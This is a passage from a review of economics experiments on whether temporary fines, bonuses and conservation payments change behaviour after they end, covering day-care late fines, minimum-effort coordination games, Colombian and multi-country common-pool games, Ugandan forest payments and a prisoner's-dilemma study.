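The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe and looked into how the researchers had collected the data. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, he objected that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to speak to the teachers. His objections do not show that the records were wrong. Centres may have recorded lateness more carefully once money depended on it. This could have produced some of the increase, but it does not explain why recorded lateness was unusually low in the first week of the fine or why it stayed high after the fine ended.

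The set of centres also changed between the draft and the published article. The 1998 draft covers seven fined centres, one more than the article, and lateness did not increase at the additional centre. It averaged 6.25 late arrivals a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. Gneezy and Rustichini write in the draft that they dropped one of the original twelve centres because of incomplete records, and in the article that they dropped two. However, the draft's regressions use 140 observations from the fined centres, or 20 weeks for each of the seven, so no weeks appear to be missing for the additional centre. The researchers may have found a fault in its records later. Including it would reduce the average increase from 10.7 to 9.0 late arrivals a week, which is still large.

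Gneezy and Rustichini ran the experiment again, partly in response to Rubinstein. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) covers ten centres over 18 weeks. Six of them had a 10-shekel fine that ended at the start of week 16. This time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them with questions. Lateness again rose under the fine and did not fall when it ended.

Lateness was significantly higher in the last three weeks than its average during the fine (p = 0.0045). But that average includes the fine's first weeks, when lateness may still have been rising. In the original experiment, the same comparison gives an increase from 16.4 to 18.7, although lateness had already levelled off at about 18.5 before the fine ended.

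The second study also recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. They may have valued the extra time most, or they may have been the ones held back by fear of something worse, so the finding fits either explanation.

Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that a small flat fine increased lateness at these centres and that the increase lasted at least a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence that fines permanently destroy goodwill, because the same researchers ran both studies, used the same fine, and observed the centres for no more than four weeks after it ended.

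### Late fines that reduced lateness

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had more success with late fines at its 32 after-school centres. From January 2013, parents paid between 1 and 10 euros, depending on their income, for each 15 minutes they were late, although a single delay of up to 15 minutes was free. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

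The estimate for 2012 comes from only 11 centres with complete records, and there was no control group. At those centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157. They fell at seven centres, rose at three and stayed the same at one. Staff may have recorded late pick-ups less completely before the fines began, in which case the true decline was larger.

Deschamps and Pénin attribute the difference from Haifa to the design of the fines. The town spent a year planning them with parents and staff, and justified them by the trouble that lateness caused employees. It also warned that it could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, so parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen. The success fits the information explanation, but any of these features could have been responsible, because the town introduced them all together. Before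 the fines, parents in Asnières were also late for only about 0.6 percent of pick-ups, far less often than in Haifa. The town did not withdraw the fines during the study, so the results do not show whether punctuality would have lasted without them.

In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the Haifa result, including the withdrawal of the fine, by surveying people online about how they would behave in a similar day-care situation. Respondents expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their answers returned to the original level when it ended. Metcalf and colleagues did not find the change in moral concerns that the purchase explanation requires.

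The survey gives some reason to doubt that every small fine will backfire, but it is a weak test of what happened in Haifa. Respondents only imagined a fine, while parents in Haifa had months to find out how a centre would react to lateness and to see other parents arrive late. If that experience changed the parents' behaviour, respondents would probably not have predicted it.

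## Temporary bonuses in coordination games and public goods games

One explanation for the lasting lateness in Haifa is that a group can settle into either of two stable patterns, with almost everyone punctual or many people late. If so, a temporary incentive might also move a group permanently from a bad pattern to a good one. Economists have tested this idea with coordination games, in which each person does best by acting as the others do.

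### The minimum-effort game

In the minimum-effort (or weak-link) game, everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group. Brandts and Cooper (2006) used it in *A Change Would Do You Good* to study organizations in which one slow worker holds up the rest. Their example is Continental Airlines in the 1990s, where a late departure tied up gates, staff and aircraft that other flights needed. An earlier working paper with the same title, Brandts and Cooper (2004), describes the experiment in detail.

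Four players act as employees of a firm. In each round, which represents a week, they choose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. An employee *i* who works hard for *E*ᵢ hours earns

πᵢ = 200 − 5 × *E*ᵢ + *B* × (lowest effort in the group)

in experimental pesetas, 500 of which were worth a dollar or a euro. *B* is the bonus rate. An hour of effort always costs the employee 5 pesetas, but it earns a bonus only if it raises the group's lowest effort.

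| Situation | Employee's pay, bonus rate 6 | Employee's pay, bonus rate 14 |
|---|---|---|
| All four choose 0 hours | 200 | 200 |
| All four choose 40 hours | 240 | 560 |
| Employee chooses 40, the others 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employee chooses 0, the others 40 | 200 | 200 |

At a bonus rate of 6, an employee whose colleagues all choose 40 hours earns 240 pesetas by matching them, 230 by choosing 30 hours and 200 by choosing none. So even someone who cares only about money will keep choosing 40 hours without any sanction, as long as the others do. In the public goods game, such a person earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others contribute.

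Low effort is just as stable, because an employee who works hard when the others don't loses money. An outcome is called an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has five equilibria, one for each level of effort.

Which of them a group reaches depends on what its members expect. Suppose an employee is choosing between 40 hours and none, and thinks that each of the other three will choose 40 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Choosing 0 pays 200 pesetas for certain. Choosing 40 pays 40 × *B* if all three others do the same and nothing if any of them does not, so it is the better choice only if

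*p*³ > 5/*B*

At a rate of 6, the employee has to be at least 94 percent sure of each colleague. At a rate of 14, about 71 percent is enough. (Brandts and Cooper give 76 percent, but their own payoffs imply the lower figure.)

This condition applies both before a bonus is raised and after it returns to its old level. At a rate of 6, a group at 0 hours will stay there unless its members become almost certain that the others will raise their hours, and a group at 40 will stay there only while its members remain almost certain that the others will stay too.

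### Raising the bonus

In autumn 2002, Brandts and Cooper ran the experiment with students in Barcelona and Cleveland. They analysed 58 fixed groups that played three blocks of ten rounds. Players learned the bonus rate at the start of each block and did not know what would follow. After each round, they saw all four effort levels in their group, but not who had chosen each one.

The rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. Average effort fell from 20.9 hours in round 1 to 8.3 in round 10, when at least one member chose 0 in 45 of the 58 groups. The rate then rose in all but ten groups. The table shows average individual effort, in hours, over the next ten rounds.

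| Bonus rate in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no increase) | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| 14 | 26.7 | 25.7 |

Raising the bonus rate increased effort, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. If anything, the highest rate worked worst. Brandts and Cooper conclude that an increase serves mainly as a signal. Most players probably understood that everyone would be better off at 40 hours but didn't know when the others would try for it, and the announcement let them all try at the same time.

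The announcement did not raise effort lastingly without a higher rate. In the ten groups whose rate stayed at 6, play also stopped and resumed after round 10. Average effort rose from 9.0 to 16.3 hours, a typical restart effect, but returned to its old level by round 15. The lowest effort in these groups, which determines pay, hardly changed.

Many groups failed to recover even with a higher bonus. Of the 38 groups whose lowest effort was 0 hours before the bonus rose, 15 had all four members at 40 hours by round 20, while 11 still had at least one member at 0. Groups tended to do better when more members immediately raised their effort by at least 20 hours. The lowest effort in round 20 averaged 15.6 hours in groups where only one member did so, compared with 30.0 in groups where all four did.

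### Cutting it again

Of the 29 groups with a bonus rate of 14, ten kept that rate after round 20, nine had it cut to 10, and ten returned to the original rate of 6. Brandts and Cooper write in their 2006 abstract that such reductions had little effect on behaviour.

This is accurate for the cut to 10, after which the groups' average minimum effort rose. After the return to 6, the average fell sharply but stayed above its level in the first ten rounds. Two of the ten groups had never risen above a minimum of 0. Of the other eight, four ended at their round-20 minimum and four ended at a lower one. Of the ten groups that kept the rate of 14, nine had the same minimum in round 29 as in round 20.

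In the working paper's regressions, effort in rounds 21 to 25 was significantly lower in groups whose bonus had returned to 6 than in groups that had kept a bonus of 14. This was true in all four versions of the analysis, but in rounds 26 to 30 the difference was significant in only one. Brandts and Cooper describe the difference as generally not significant, which fits the later rounds but not the earlier ones.

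Their evidence that some of the improvement lasted is stronger. In nearly all versions of the analysis, effort after the return to 6 was clearly higher than in rounds 6 to 10, when the rate had also been 6. No group played all 30 rounds at a rate of 6, so the comparison is between earlier and later rounds. However, the ten groups that stayed at 6 until round 20 showed no sign of recovering on their own, so they probably would not have recovered in the next ten rounds either.

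### Why some groups held together

In two of the eight successful groups, all four members stayed at 40 hours. In the other six, at least one member cut back in round 21. In two of those six, the members who had not cut back kept their effort up, and the group recovered. In the other four, at least one more member cut back in round 22, and the group settled at a lower level.

The payoffs help explain why patience was hard. If three members choose 40 hours and the fourth drops to 30, each of the three earns 50 pesetas less that round than if they had also chosen 30. If the fourth then returns to 40, everyone earns more per round than they would at 30. The gain is 10 pesetas at a bonus rate of 6 and 50 pesetas at a rate of 10, so it takes five rounds to make up the loss from one round of patience at the lower rate, but only one round at the higher rate. This may be why the smaller cut did so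 little damage.

Brandts and Cooper recommend "shock therapy", a temporary increase that a company withdraws once its employees have changed their behaviour. The firm in the experiment earns

100 + (60 − 4 × *B*) × (lowest effort in the group)

With everyone at 40 hours, the firm earns 260 pesetas at a bonus rate of 14 and 1,540 at a rate of 6, so it has good reason to cut a high bonus. But a rate of 8 raised effort at least as much as a rate of 14, and a firm that kept it permanently would earn 1,220 with full effort. If that firm cut the rate from 8 to 6, it would gain 320 pesetas if effort held and lose 1,120 if effort fell to 0, so the cut would be worthwhile only if effort had at least a 78 percent chance of holding. In the experiment, effort held in half of the successful groups. The comparison is rough, because those groups had started from a rate of 14 and effort did not always fall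 to 0 when it dropped, but it suggests that a small permanent bonus can be better than a large temporary one.

### Flat incentives that had little lasting effect

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. Their groups also played a minimum-effort game and settled at the inefficient outcome. The groups then received a temporary flat incentive, either a reward if effort was high enough or a penalty if it was too low. Some incentives were substantial sums of money and others were nominal. Some depended on reaching the best possible outcome, while others applied to a wider range of outcomes.

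All these incentives improved coordination while they lasted. Even the nominal ones helped, which fits the idea that an incentive can work as a signal. But after Hamman and colleagues removed the incentives, groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome. Bruttel and Friehe point out that the experiment also included groups that never had an incentive. It therefore had a control group for all 30 rounds, unlike Brandts and Cooper's experiment.

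The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Part of the good result in Barcelona and Cleveland comes from groups that kept a higher bonus than they had started with. The fair comparison is with the groups that went back to the original rate. Of the eight successful groups among them, four lost at least some of their gains. With so few groups, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent, so some of the disagreement could be due to chance.

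The form of the incentive may also matter. Brandts and Cooper's bonus grew with every extra hour of minimum effort, so a group could raise its effort gradually and earn more with each increase. A flat reward for reaching a target pays nothing for getting closer to it. Members who reach the target learn that the others will work for the reward, but learn little about whether the others would match their increases in effort without one. The end of a reward is also more noticeable than a change in a rate. If announcing an incentive can prompt everyone to raise their effort together, announcing its removal could prompt them to lower it together. Neither experiment tested these explanations by comparing flat with proportional incentives.

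What players can see may also affect how long effort lasts. Brandts and Cooper's players saw all four effort levels, whereas earlier experiments with this game had usually shown only the lowest. If one player drops to 30 while the other three stay at 40, players who see only the minimum can't tell whether one person or most of the group has cut back. Brandts and Cooper report that in a related experiment, groups were much less likely to recover after a bonus increase if players saw only the minimum. They do not report whether seeing all four levels also helps groups sustain effort after a bonus cut, but it would be surprising if it helped only after an increase.

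### Did cooperation in Konstanz fall below the control group?

In the Konstanz experiment described earlier, Bruttel and Friehe gave new groups a higher return on contributions or cheaper punishment from the start, instead of rescuing groups that had already failed. In *Can short-term incentives induce long-lasting cooperation?* (2014), they report that cooperation deteriorated rapidly after these advantages ended and eventually trended below that of the control group, which is relevant to whether temporary incentives do harm.

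The tests in their 2011 working paper do not show that cooperation fell below the control group's level. In rounds 19 and 20, groups that had had the higher return did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.83 and 0.82), and neither did groups that had had cheaper punishment (p = 0.58 and 0.20).

The downward trend is statistically clear compared with the control groups, both after the higher return (p = 0.009) and after cheaper punishment (p = 0.002). But the groups that had lost the higher return started round 11 above the control groups, so they could decline a good deal just by falling to the control groups' level.

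The results may differ from those of the minimum-effort game because ending the incentive affected the equilibria differently. In the minimum-effort game, full effort remained stable for every group when the bonus rate fell from 14 to 6. In Konstanz, the lower return gave people a stronger reason to free-ride. For each token they kept, players gave up 0.5 tokens in returns from the pot during the first ten rounds, but only 0.3 afterwards. In the fairness model described at the start, full contributions are stable at the higher return if each member's β is above 0.5, and at the lower return only if it is above 0.7. A group whose least fair-minded member had a β of 0.6 could therefore have sustained full contributions for ten rounds and then lost them, even if everyone had come to expect the others to contribute fully. Peer punishment, which the model leaves out, could still have kept that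 member contributing.

Some players reacted to the lower return at once. From round 10 to round 11, contributions fell by an average of 1.1 tokens in the groups that lost the higher return and by 0.25 in the control groups, although the difference between these declines was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

### Lasting effects without a change in values

In the minimum-effort game, an incentive can permanently change the behavior of people who care only about money. Such a person chooses 0 hours in round 10, when the others choose 0, and 40 hours in round 30, when the others choose 40. Their goals and the bonus rate are the same in both rounds. Only their expectations differ, because the temporary bonus gave the group ten rounds of high effort to observe.

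Brandts and Cooper did not ask players what they expected from each other, so this explanation rests on how players behaved, much of which fits it. A small bonus increase worked as well as a large one, which makes sense if players mainly used the increase as a cue for when to raise their effort. Members also often tried harder after seeing others do so. In groups that had been at a minimum of 0, members who still chose 0 hours in round 11 chose 14.2 on average in round 12, after seeing others' higher effort.

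A standard learning model, in which most players favour whatever would have paid well in the past, did not reproduce this response. Brandts and Cooper fitted the model to the rounds before the increase and simulated the rounds after it. Simulated players who chose 0 in round 11 averaged only 2.6 hours in round 12, and effort in the groups fell back. Real players seem to have understood why the others were working harder and to have joined them.

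A habit of working hard could also have kept effort up after the bonus returned to 6, but people acting only from habit should have carried on for at least a while whatever their colleagues did. Habit therefore does not easily explain why one member's lapse could bring down a whole group within a few rounds. The collapse is easier to explain if people were working because they expected the others to work, since they would then have had reason to stop as soon as somebody else did.

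Expectations can also become harder to change. In groups whose bonus rate stayed at 6 for 20 rounds before rising to 14, members at first raised their effort as much as members of groups that had waited only ten rounds. But in the groups that had waited longer, those who raised their effort were more likely to give up when others did not follow quickly. The resulting difference was modest and significant only in some analyses. It fits the idea that a longer run of failure makes people more pessimistic, so they need more evidence before they trust a recovery.

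In a public goods game, by contrast, expectations can sustain cooperation only if members also want to match each other's contributions. The Strasbourg groups that split between high and low contributions after punishment ended may have differed in whether their members wanted to do this.

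## Fines and payments withdrawn from villagers who share a resource

Most of the experiments so far involved strangers, but villagers who live beside a forest or fishery may have shared it with the same neighbours for decades. Researchers have run games in these villages to see how people respond to outside rules and payments, and a few have studied what happened after real conservation payments ended.

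### The common-pool game

Many of these experiments use the common-pool game, in which each person chooses how much to take from a shared resource and heavy use lowers everyone's return. Taking little is the equivalent of contributing in the public goods game.

Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas (2007), in *Institutions influence preferences*, used a simple version with villagers from five Colombian communities that depended on a shared resource such as fish or water. In each round, five players each took between one and eight tokens. A player who took *x* tokens while the others took an average of *y* earned

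π = 800 + 40*x* − 2.5*x*² − 80*y*

| What the other four do | Earnings from taking 1 token | Earnings from taking 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 1 | 757.5 | 880 |
| Each takes 8 | 197.5 | 320 |

Taking eight tokens instead of one always earns a player 122.5 more points and reduces the earnings of each of the other four players by 140 points. A player who cares only about money will therefore take eight whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all took one.

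In some versions, the most profitable choice depends on how much the others take, because a badly damaged resource is hardly worth exploiting further. The first Colombian experiment, which had a weakly enforced rule, was one of these.

### A quota with few inspections

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) compared an outside rule with face-to-face talk in experiments run in the summer of 1998. The 112 participants lived in three rural areas of Colombia and played in 14 groups of eight. In each round, players chose how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering caused soil erosion, which made the water worse for everyone. If all eight players chose one month, each earned 645 points. If all chose six, the equilibrium for selfish players, each earned 155.

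After eight to eleven rounds, five of the groups received a quota of one month. In each round a player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, and anyone caught over the quota lost 100 points for every extra month, so the expected penalty was only 6.25 points per extra month. The other nine groups had no quota, but their members could now talk for three minutes between rounds.

The table shows the average number of months per player. The figures for the middle rounds follow from the averages Cardenas and colleagues give for the whole stage.

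| Rounds | Quota groups | Talking groups |
|---|---|---|
| Last three before the change | 4.13 | 4.40 |
| First three after it | 2.60 | 3.70 |
| Middle three | about 3.5 | about 3.4 |
| Last three | 4.13 | 3.54 |

In the first round with the quota, average extraction dropped below two months. It must have averaged over 2.9 months in the next two rounds, and by the end it was back to its level before the quota. Extraction in the groups that talked fell less at first but stayed down.

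This experiment tests weak enforcement rather than withdrawal, because the quota and the inspections continued until the last round. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that others run the experiment in reverse, starting with regulation and then removing it. Their results show that compliance can disappear while a sanction is still in force, as people find out how little it costs to break the rule.

Cardenas and colleagues go further and conclude that the quota crowded out concern for others. They measure this concern by how many months players stayed below the most profitable choice. The gap shrank from 3.53 months in the last rounds before the quota to 1.66 in the last rounds under it. If one unusual group that largely obeyed the quota is left out, the gap under the quota was only 0.39 months, close to pure self-interest.

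The measure can show a change in motives even when a player's behavior has not changed. Suppose the other seven players take 34 months in total. Without the quota, the most profitable choice is eight months, which earns 324 points, while five months earns 314. The small expected penalty makes five months the most profitable choice. A player who takes five months throughout will therefore seem to have lost all concern for others, although they were giving up only ten points at first. The players also had no table of expected penalties, so many of them may have ignored the penalties.

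The claim that the quota left villagers worse off is uncertain too. Villagers earned an average of 403 pesos a round in the last three rounds before the quota and 366 in the last three under it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Over the whole regulated stage, they earned more than before (449 pesos compared with 377).

### Fines that villagers could reject

Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues studied 64 groups over 20 rounds. Eight control groups played under the same rules throughout. After round 10, the experimenter explained to the other 56 groups that everyone would earn most if each person took only one token, and that a fine would help achieve this. He then either imposed the fine or let the group vote on it.

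After each round with fines, he inspected one of the five players at random and privately fined them for each token above the first. The high fine was 175 points per extra token, or 35 on average given the one-in-five chance of inspection, which was enough to make one token the most profitable choice. The low fine was 50 points per extra token, or 10 on average, so a selfish player should have cut back only from eight tokens to six.

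| Rule in force | Tokens a selfish player would take | Average tokens taken |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 8 | 4.6 |
| High fine (14 groups) | 1 | 2.3 |
| Low fine (26 groups) | 6 | 2.7 |
| Fine rejected by vote (16 groups) | 8 | 3.7 |

The low fine worked nearly as well as the high one, and cooperation remained high under both. In the 16 groups that rejected a fine, extraction also fell sharply in round 11, even though players faced no penalty. Average extraction then rose gradually to its original level, but individual groups commonly cooperated for several rounds and then suddenly stopped.

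The researchers never withdrew a fine, so these results do not directly measure persistence, but they show that stating a rule can reduce extraction for a while without any penalty. People still remember the rule after a sanction ends, so high cooperation in the first rounds after withdrawal may come from this memory rather than from having faced penalties. The comparison with the control groups is imperfect because groups decided whether to reject the fine, and those that did may already have differed from the others.

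Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the rule changes people's motives. They estimate that 12 percent of players were cooperative without a fine, about 80 percent with a fine, and 98 percent in groups that had rejected a fine. In the groups that rejected it, most of the cooperative players were conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if others do, so a few violations could start a collapse. Under a fine, most of the cooperative players cooperated whatever the others did. The researchers suggest the fine removed the urge to retaliate against people who took too much.

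The estimates come from how much people took, not from asking them what they thought was right, so a player who took one token to please the experimenter, or because the others seemed likely to do the same, could count as newly moral. A version of the model with fixed motives predicted the last round almost as well. Its average error in the low-fine groups was 0.79 tokens, compared with 0.68 when motives could change, and the differences elsewhere were smaller.

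One possible reason the low fine kept working here, while the firewood quota failed, is that it took back a larger share of the gain from overuse. On average, the fine took back 70 of the 122.5 points that a player gained by taking eight tokens instead of one. In the firewood game, a player whose neighbours all obeyed the quota gained 246 points by gathering for eight months, and the expected penalty took back only 44 of them. Inspections were also over three times as likely in this later experiment, and the experimenter had explained why the fine was in the players' interest.

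### Punishment and communication removed in the laboratory

Neither Colombian experiment shows what happens after people lose the chance to talk. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on a shared resource that removed both communication and peer punishment. Its 165 participants, in 33 groups of five, moved figures around a computer screen to collect tokens worth two cents each. Tokens grew back only if players left enough of them uncollected. A group that took everything at once collected little more than the 210 tokens it started with, while a group that let tokens grow back could collect about 665 in a four-minute period.

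Each group played six periods. In three of them, players could send each other text messages before the period began, or pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. In the other three, they could do neither. About half the groups had these options in the first three periods, and the rest had them in the last three.

Groups that started out unable to communicate or punish collected all the tokens on the screen within about 90 seconds. Groups that could send messages often agreed to wait for a set time so that the tokens could grow back. When they could no longer communicate, they did not collect significantly fewer tokens. But groups that had been able to both communicate and punish collected significantly fewer once they could do neither.

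A regression gives a sense of the size of these lasting effects. Having been able to communicate in the first three periods raised the number of tokens a group collected by 121 per period, while having been able to punish lowered it by 32. For groups that had had both options, the estimates imply

121 − 32 − 17 = 72 tokens

more per period than for groups with no such history. Their cooperation fell, but apparently not all the way. No group played all six periods without either option, however, so the comparison is partly between later and earlier periods.

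Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishment weakened the groups' agreements, because the later fall occurred in groups that had used it. But these groups may have punished more because they already had more members who broke agreements. Without messages, a player who lost two tokens as punishment could not know whether they had gone too fast, taken too much or collected in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down only in groups that could communicate.

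### A bonus withdrawn in five countries

The largest of these experiments used a payment instead of punishment. It involved 1,200 forest users from 54 villages in Bolivia, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They played in groups of eight for 24 rounds, and each player could harvest up to ten trees a round.

The rules changed only for the middle eight rounds, when 50 groups could earn a bonus, 50 could talk before each round, and 50 could do both. The bonus was the same for every member of a group. It was certain if nobody harvested anything, and the chance of getting it fell to zero as the group's harvest approached half the forest. Even with the bonus, a selfish player would have earned the most by harvesting ten trees.

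| Change in rounds 9–16 | Trees per player, rounds 1–8 | Rounds 9–16 | Rounds 17–24 | Share of the reduction that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 3.60 | 2.93 | 3.45 | 23% |
| Talk | 3.45 | 2.58 | 2.78 | 76% |
| Both | 3.45 | 1.79 | 2.65 | 48% |

The lasting effect of the bonus alone was small and no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted each group once instead of analysing every player's choice in every round (p = 0.13). The effects of talking were clear in both analyses.

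As in the second Strasbourg experiment, no control group played all the rounds under unchanged rules, so ordinary decay and restart effects could distort the comparison with the first eight rounds. Comparing the bonus groups with the talking groups avoids this problem, because both stopped and restarted at the same points. Talking lowered the later harvest by about half a tree per player per round more than the bonus did.

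After the bonus ended, harvests did not rise above their starting level, which is some evidence against crowding out. The researchers suggest that people who live off a forest already think about money when they decide how much to harvest, so a payment has little other motivation to displace. Fewer than 5 percent of participants said they visited the forest only for enjoyment. *Ending Ecoservices Payments Does Not Crowd Out Lab-in-the-Field Forest Conservation* (Moros, Vélez and colleagues, 2022) also found no crowding out when payments ended, in an experiment with farmers in rural Colombia.

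### Uganda after the payments stopped

Some of the best evidence from a real payment programme comes from western Uganda. Jayachandran, De Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, randomly chose 60 of 121 villages for a programme that paid forest owners 70,000 shillings per hectare a year if they conserved their trees. During the two years of payments, tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in the programme villages and by 9.1 percent in the control villages. The researchers found no evidence that owners had moved their clearing to nearby land.

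*Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) used satellite images from nearly four years later. Former recipients resumed clearing forest when the payments ended. If they cleared it at the same rate as the control villages, the programme had no lasting effect on behaviour but still saved trees. Suppose a paid village and a control village each began with 100 hectares of forest. After two years, the paid village has 95.8 hectares and the control village has 90.9. If both then lose 9.1 percent of what remains, they have 87.1 and 82.6 hectares, so most of the difference remains.

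*Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* reports this pattern among 268 households in western Uganda, some of which had been paid to conserve their own forests. Recipients cleared less forest than non-recipients while the payments lasted. Four years after the payments ended, recipients no longer cleared less than non-recipients, but the forest they had saved was still there. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of randomly chosen villages, because recipients might have cleared less even without payments. Conservation was less likely to last among households with little farmland, which may have needed to clear forest to grow food.

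*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (2023) examined the long-term effects of payments in Uganda after they had ended and found no crowding out. Together with the satellite evidence, this suggests that owners mostly went back to their old behaviour when the money stopped.

The forest game in five countries gave a slightly more hopeful result for payments, especially when players could also talk to each other. One reason may be that the players shared a forest and a bonus, so each had a reason to restrain the others. The Ugandan programme paid owners to conserve their own land. They had no common harvest to agree on, and a neighbour's decision to conserve did not make conserving more profitable for them.

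### Communication, local choice or outside imposition?

The firewood quota may have had a poor result because villagers resist rules from outside, or the talking groups may have done better simply because they could make agreements. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the groups with a quota weren't allowed to talk and the groups that talked had no quota. To separate them, Cardenas and colleagues proposed giving some groups the same quota and letting them talk as well.

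The later experiments fill part of this gap. In the forest game, groups that had both talked and received a bonus harvested much less afterwards than groups that had only received the bonus. In the token game, groups that had communicated and punished also did better afterwards than groups that had only punished. Adding a bonus for groups that could talk slightly lowered their later harvests, though not by a clear margin, while adding punishment for groups that could send messages seems to have reduced their later cooperation. Communication therefore explains the lasting gains better than either incentive does.

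The effect of communication probably lasts because participants remember what they promised each other and which plan worked. In the token game they had also learned how to manage the resource, which was useful even to selfish players as long as the others waited too. The effect may not last indefinitely, since players spent only eight rounds without talk in the forest game and 12 minutes without messages in the token game.

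The evidence on letting groups choose their own rules is mixed. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee studied 40 groups in a common-pool game. Some groups voted on their conservation rules and others had rules imposed. Only some groups of each kind could enforce the rules with economic sanctions. After enforcement ended, groups that had voted continued to cooperate, while cooperation deteriorated in groups with imposed rules.

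In Colombia, by contrast, extraction under a fine did not depend significantly on whether the group had voted for it (p = 0.78 for the high fine and 0.80 for the low one). The Colombian fines stayed in force, so this result does not contradict what DeCaro and colleagues found about withdrawal. A vote may make little difference while penalties discourage violations, and matter more when only people's own commitment restrains them. The votes also differed, because the Colombian villagers could only accept or reject a rule that the experimenter had written. The next section describes laboratory experiments on public goods that compare chosen and imposed rules more thoroughly.

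### Where payments are a poor guide to sanctions

Few village experiments have withdrawn both a payment and a penalty. One that did, with 518 farmers from 25 villages, used a game about clearing forest in northern Namibia, where cleared trees hardly grow back. Hoenow and Kirk, in *Introducing and Terminating External Incentives*, describe a reward for conserving and a fee for clearing, both of which ended partway through. Hoenow, Bensch and Kirk (2026), in *Introducing and Terminating Monetary Incentives in Non-Regenerating Forests*, report that the effects of the incentives largely disappeared after their removal, with no strong evidence of lasting crowding out or crowding in.

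When a payment ends, people who conserved their forest lose income and may have to clear land to replace it, whereas people who obeyed a rule lose no income when a fine ends. A short game hardly captures this difference. The renewed clearing in Uganda could reflect a need for money, so it is weak evidence that people would break a rule just as readily after a fine ends.

Owners can also usually decline a payment, but not a fine. Moros and colleagues say that local people accept payments more readily than protected areas because payments compensate them for what they give up. Fines are more likely to cause resentment or suggest that someone has behaved badly.

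The role of trust may differ too. Before the forest game, the researchers asked participants how much they trusted other people. The bonus alone was followed by a lasting reduction of about a third of a tree per round among those whose trust was one standard deviation above average, but had practically no lasting effect among those one standard deviation below. By contrast, in the experiments by Mulder and colleagues, sanctions did the most harm where initial trust was high.

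The form of the incentive could explain this difference. A selfish player would have harvested as many trees as possible even with the bonus, so low harvests were a sign that others were willing to hold back. Trusting players may have been quicker to interpret them that way. Compliance under an effective individual fine is much weaker evidence of who would cooperate without it.

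## Generosity to strangers after enforced cooperation

Most of the experiments so far tested people in the same groups they were in while the sanction or payment was in force. A single game with strangers is a stricter test of whether motives have changed, because players have no later round to influence and don't know how the others have behaved.

Expectations can still matter, because someone who has seen group members cooperate may expect more cooperation from people in general. The dictator game limits this problem. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who makes no decisions, so the giver doesn't need to predict what the second player will do.

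Third-party punishment tests whether people also want others to follow a norm. An observer learns how one person treated another and can pay to reduce the first person's earnings. The observer lost no money from the selfish act and gains none, now or later, by punishing it.

### Cooperation that depended on future play

Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue* (2016) used both tests at Harvard University. Participants first played the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They played with one partner for a random number of rounds, then moved to another. In the long games, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the short games, the chance was 1 in 8 and the average length was 1.14 rounds.

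Two cooperators earned 4 units each per round and two defectors earned 1 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 units in the long games and 6 in the short ones, and the cooperator earned nothing. Suppose that after one defection both players defect for the rest of the game. Defecting then gains a player 1 or 2 units immediately but costs 3 units in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected loss is

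3 × δ/(1 − δ)

In the long games, a player who defected gained 1 unit but had an expected loss of 21 units from later rounds. In the short games, the gain was 2 units and the expected loss was only 0.43 units. Cooperation in the long games therefore depended on the prospect of future play and involved no fine or inspector.

The first experiment had 96 participants, who each played about 50 rounds. Players in the long games cooperated in 71 percent of decisions, compared with 15 percent for players in the short games. Peysakhovich and Rand gave the short-game players more money at the start so that both groups finished this part with similar earnings. Everyone then made several one-off decisions without learning the results.

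Two of these decisions came from the trust game, in which one player can hand over money that the experimenter triples, and the other decides how much to return. Another came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

| Decision | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Share given in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
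| Share contributed in the public goods game | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Players who handed over money in the trust game | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 38.3% | 35.0% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for handing over money in the trust game. The difference was small in the ultimatum game, where even a selfish player has reason to make a decent offer.

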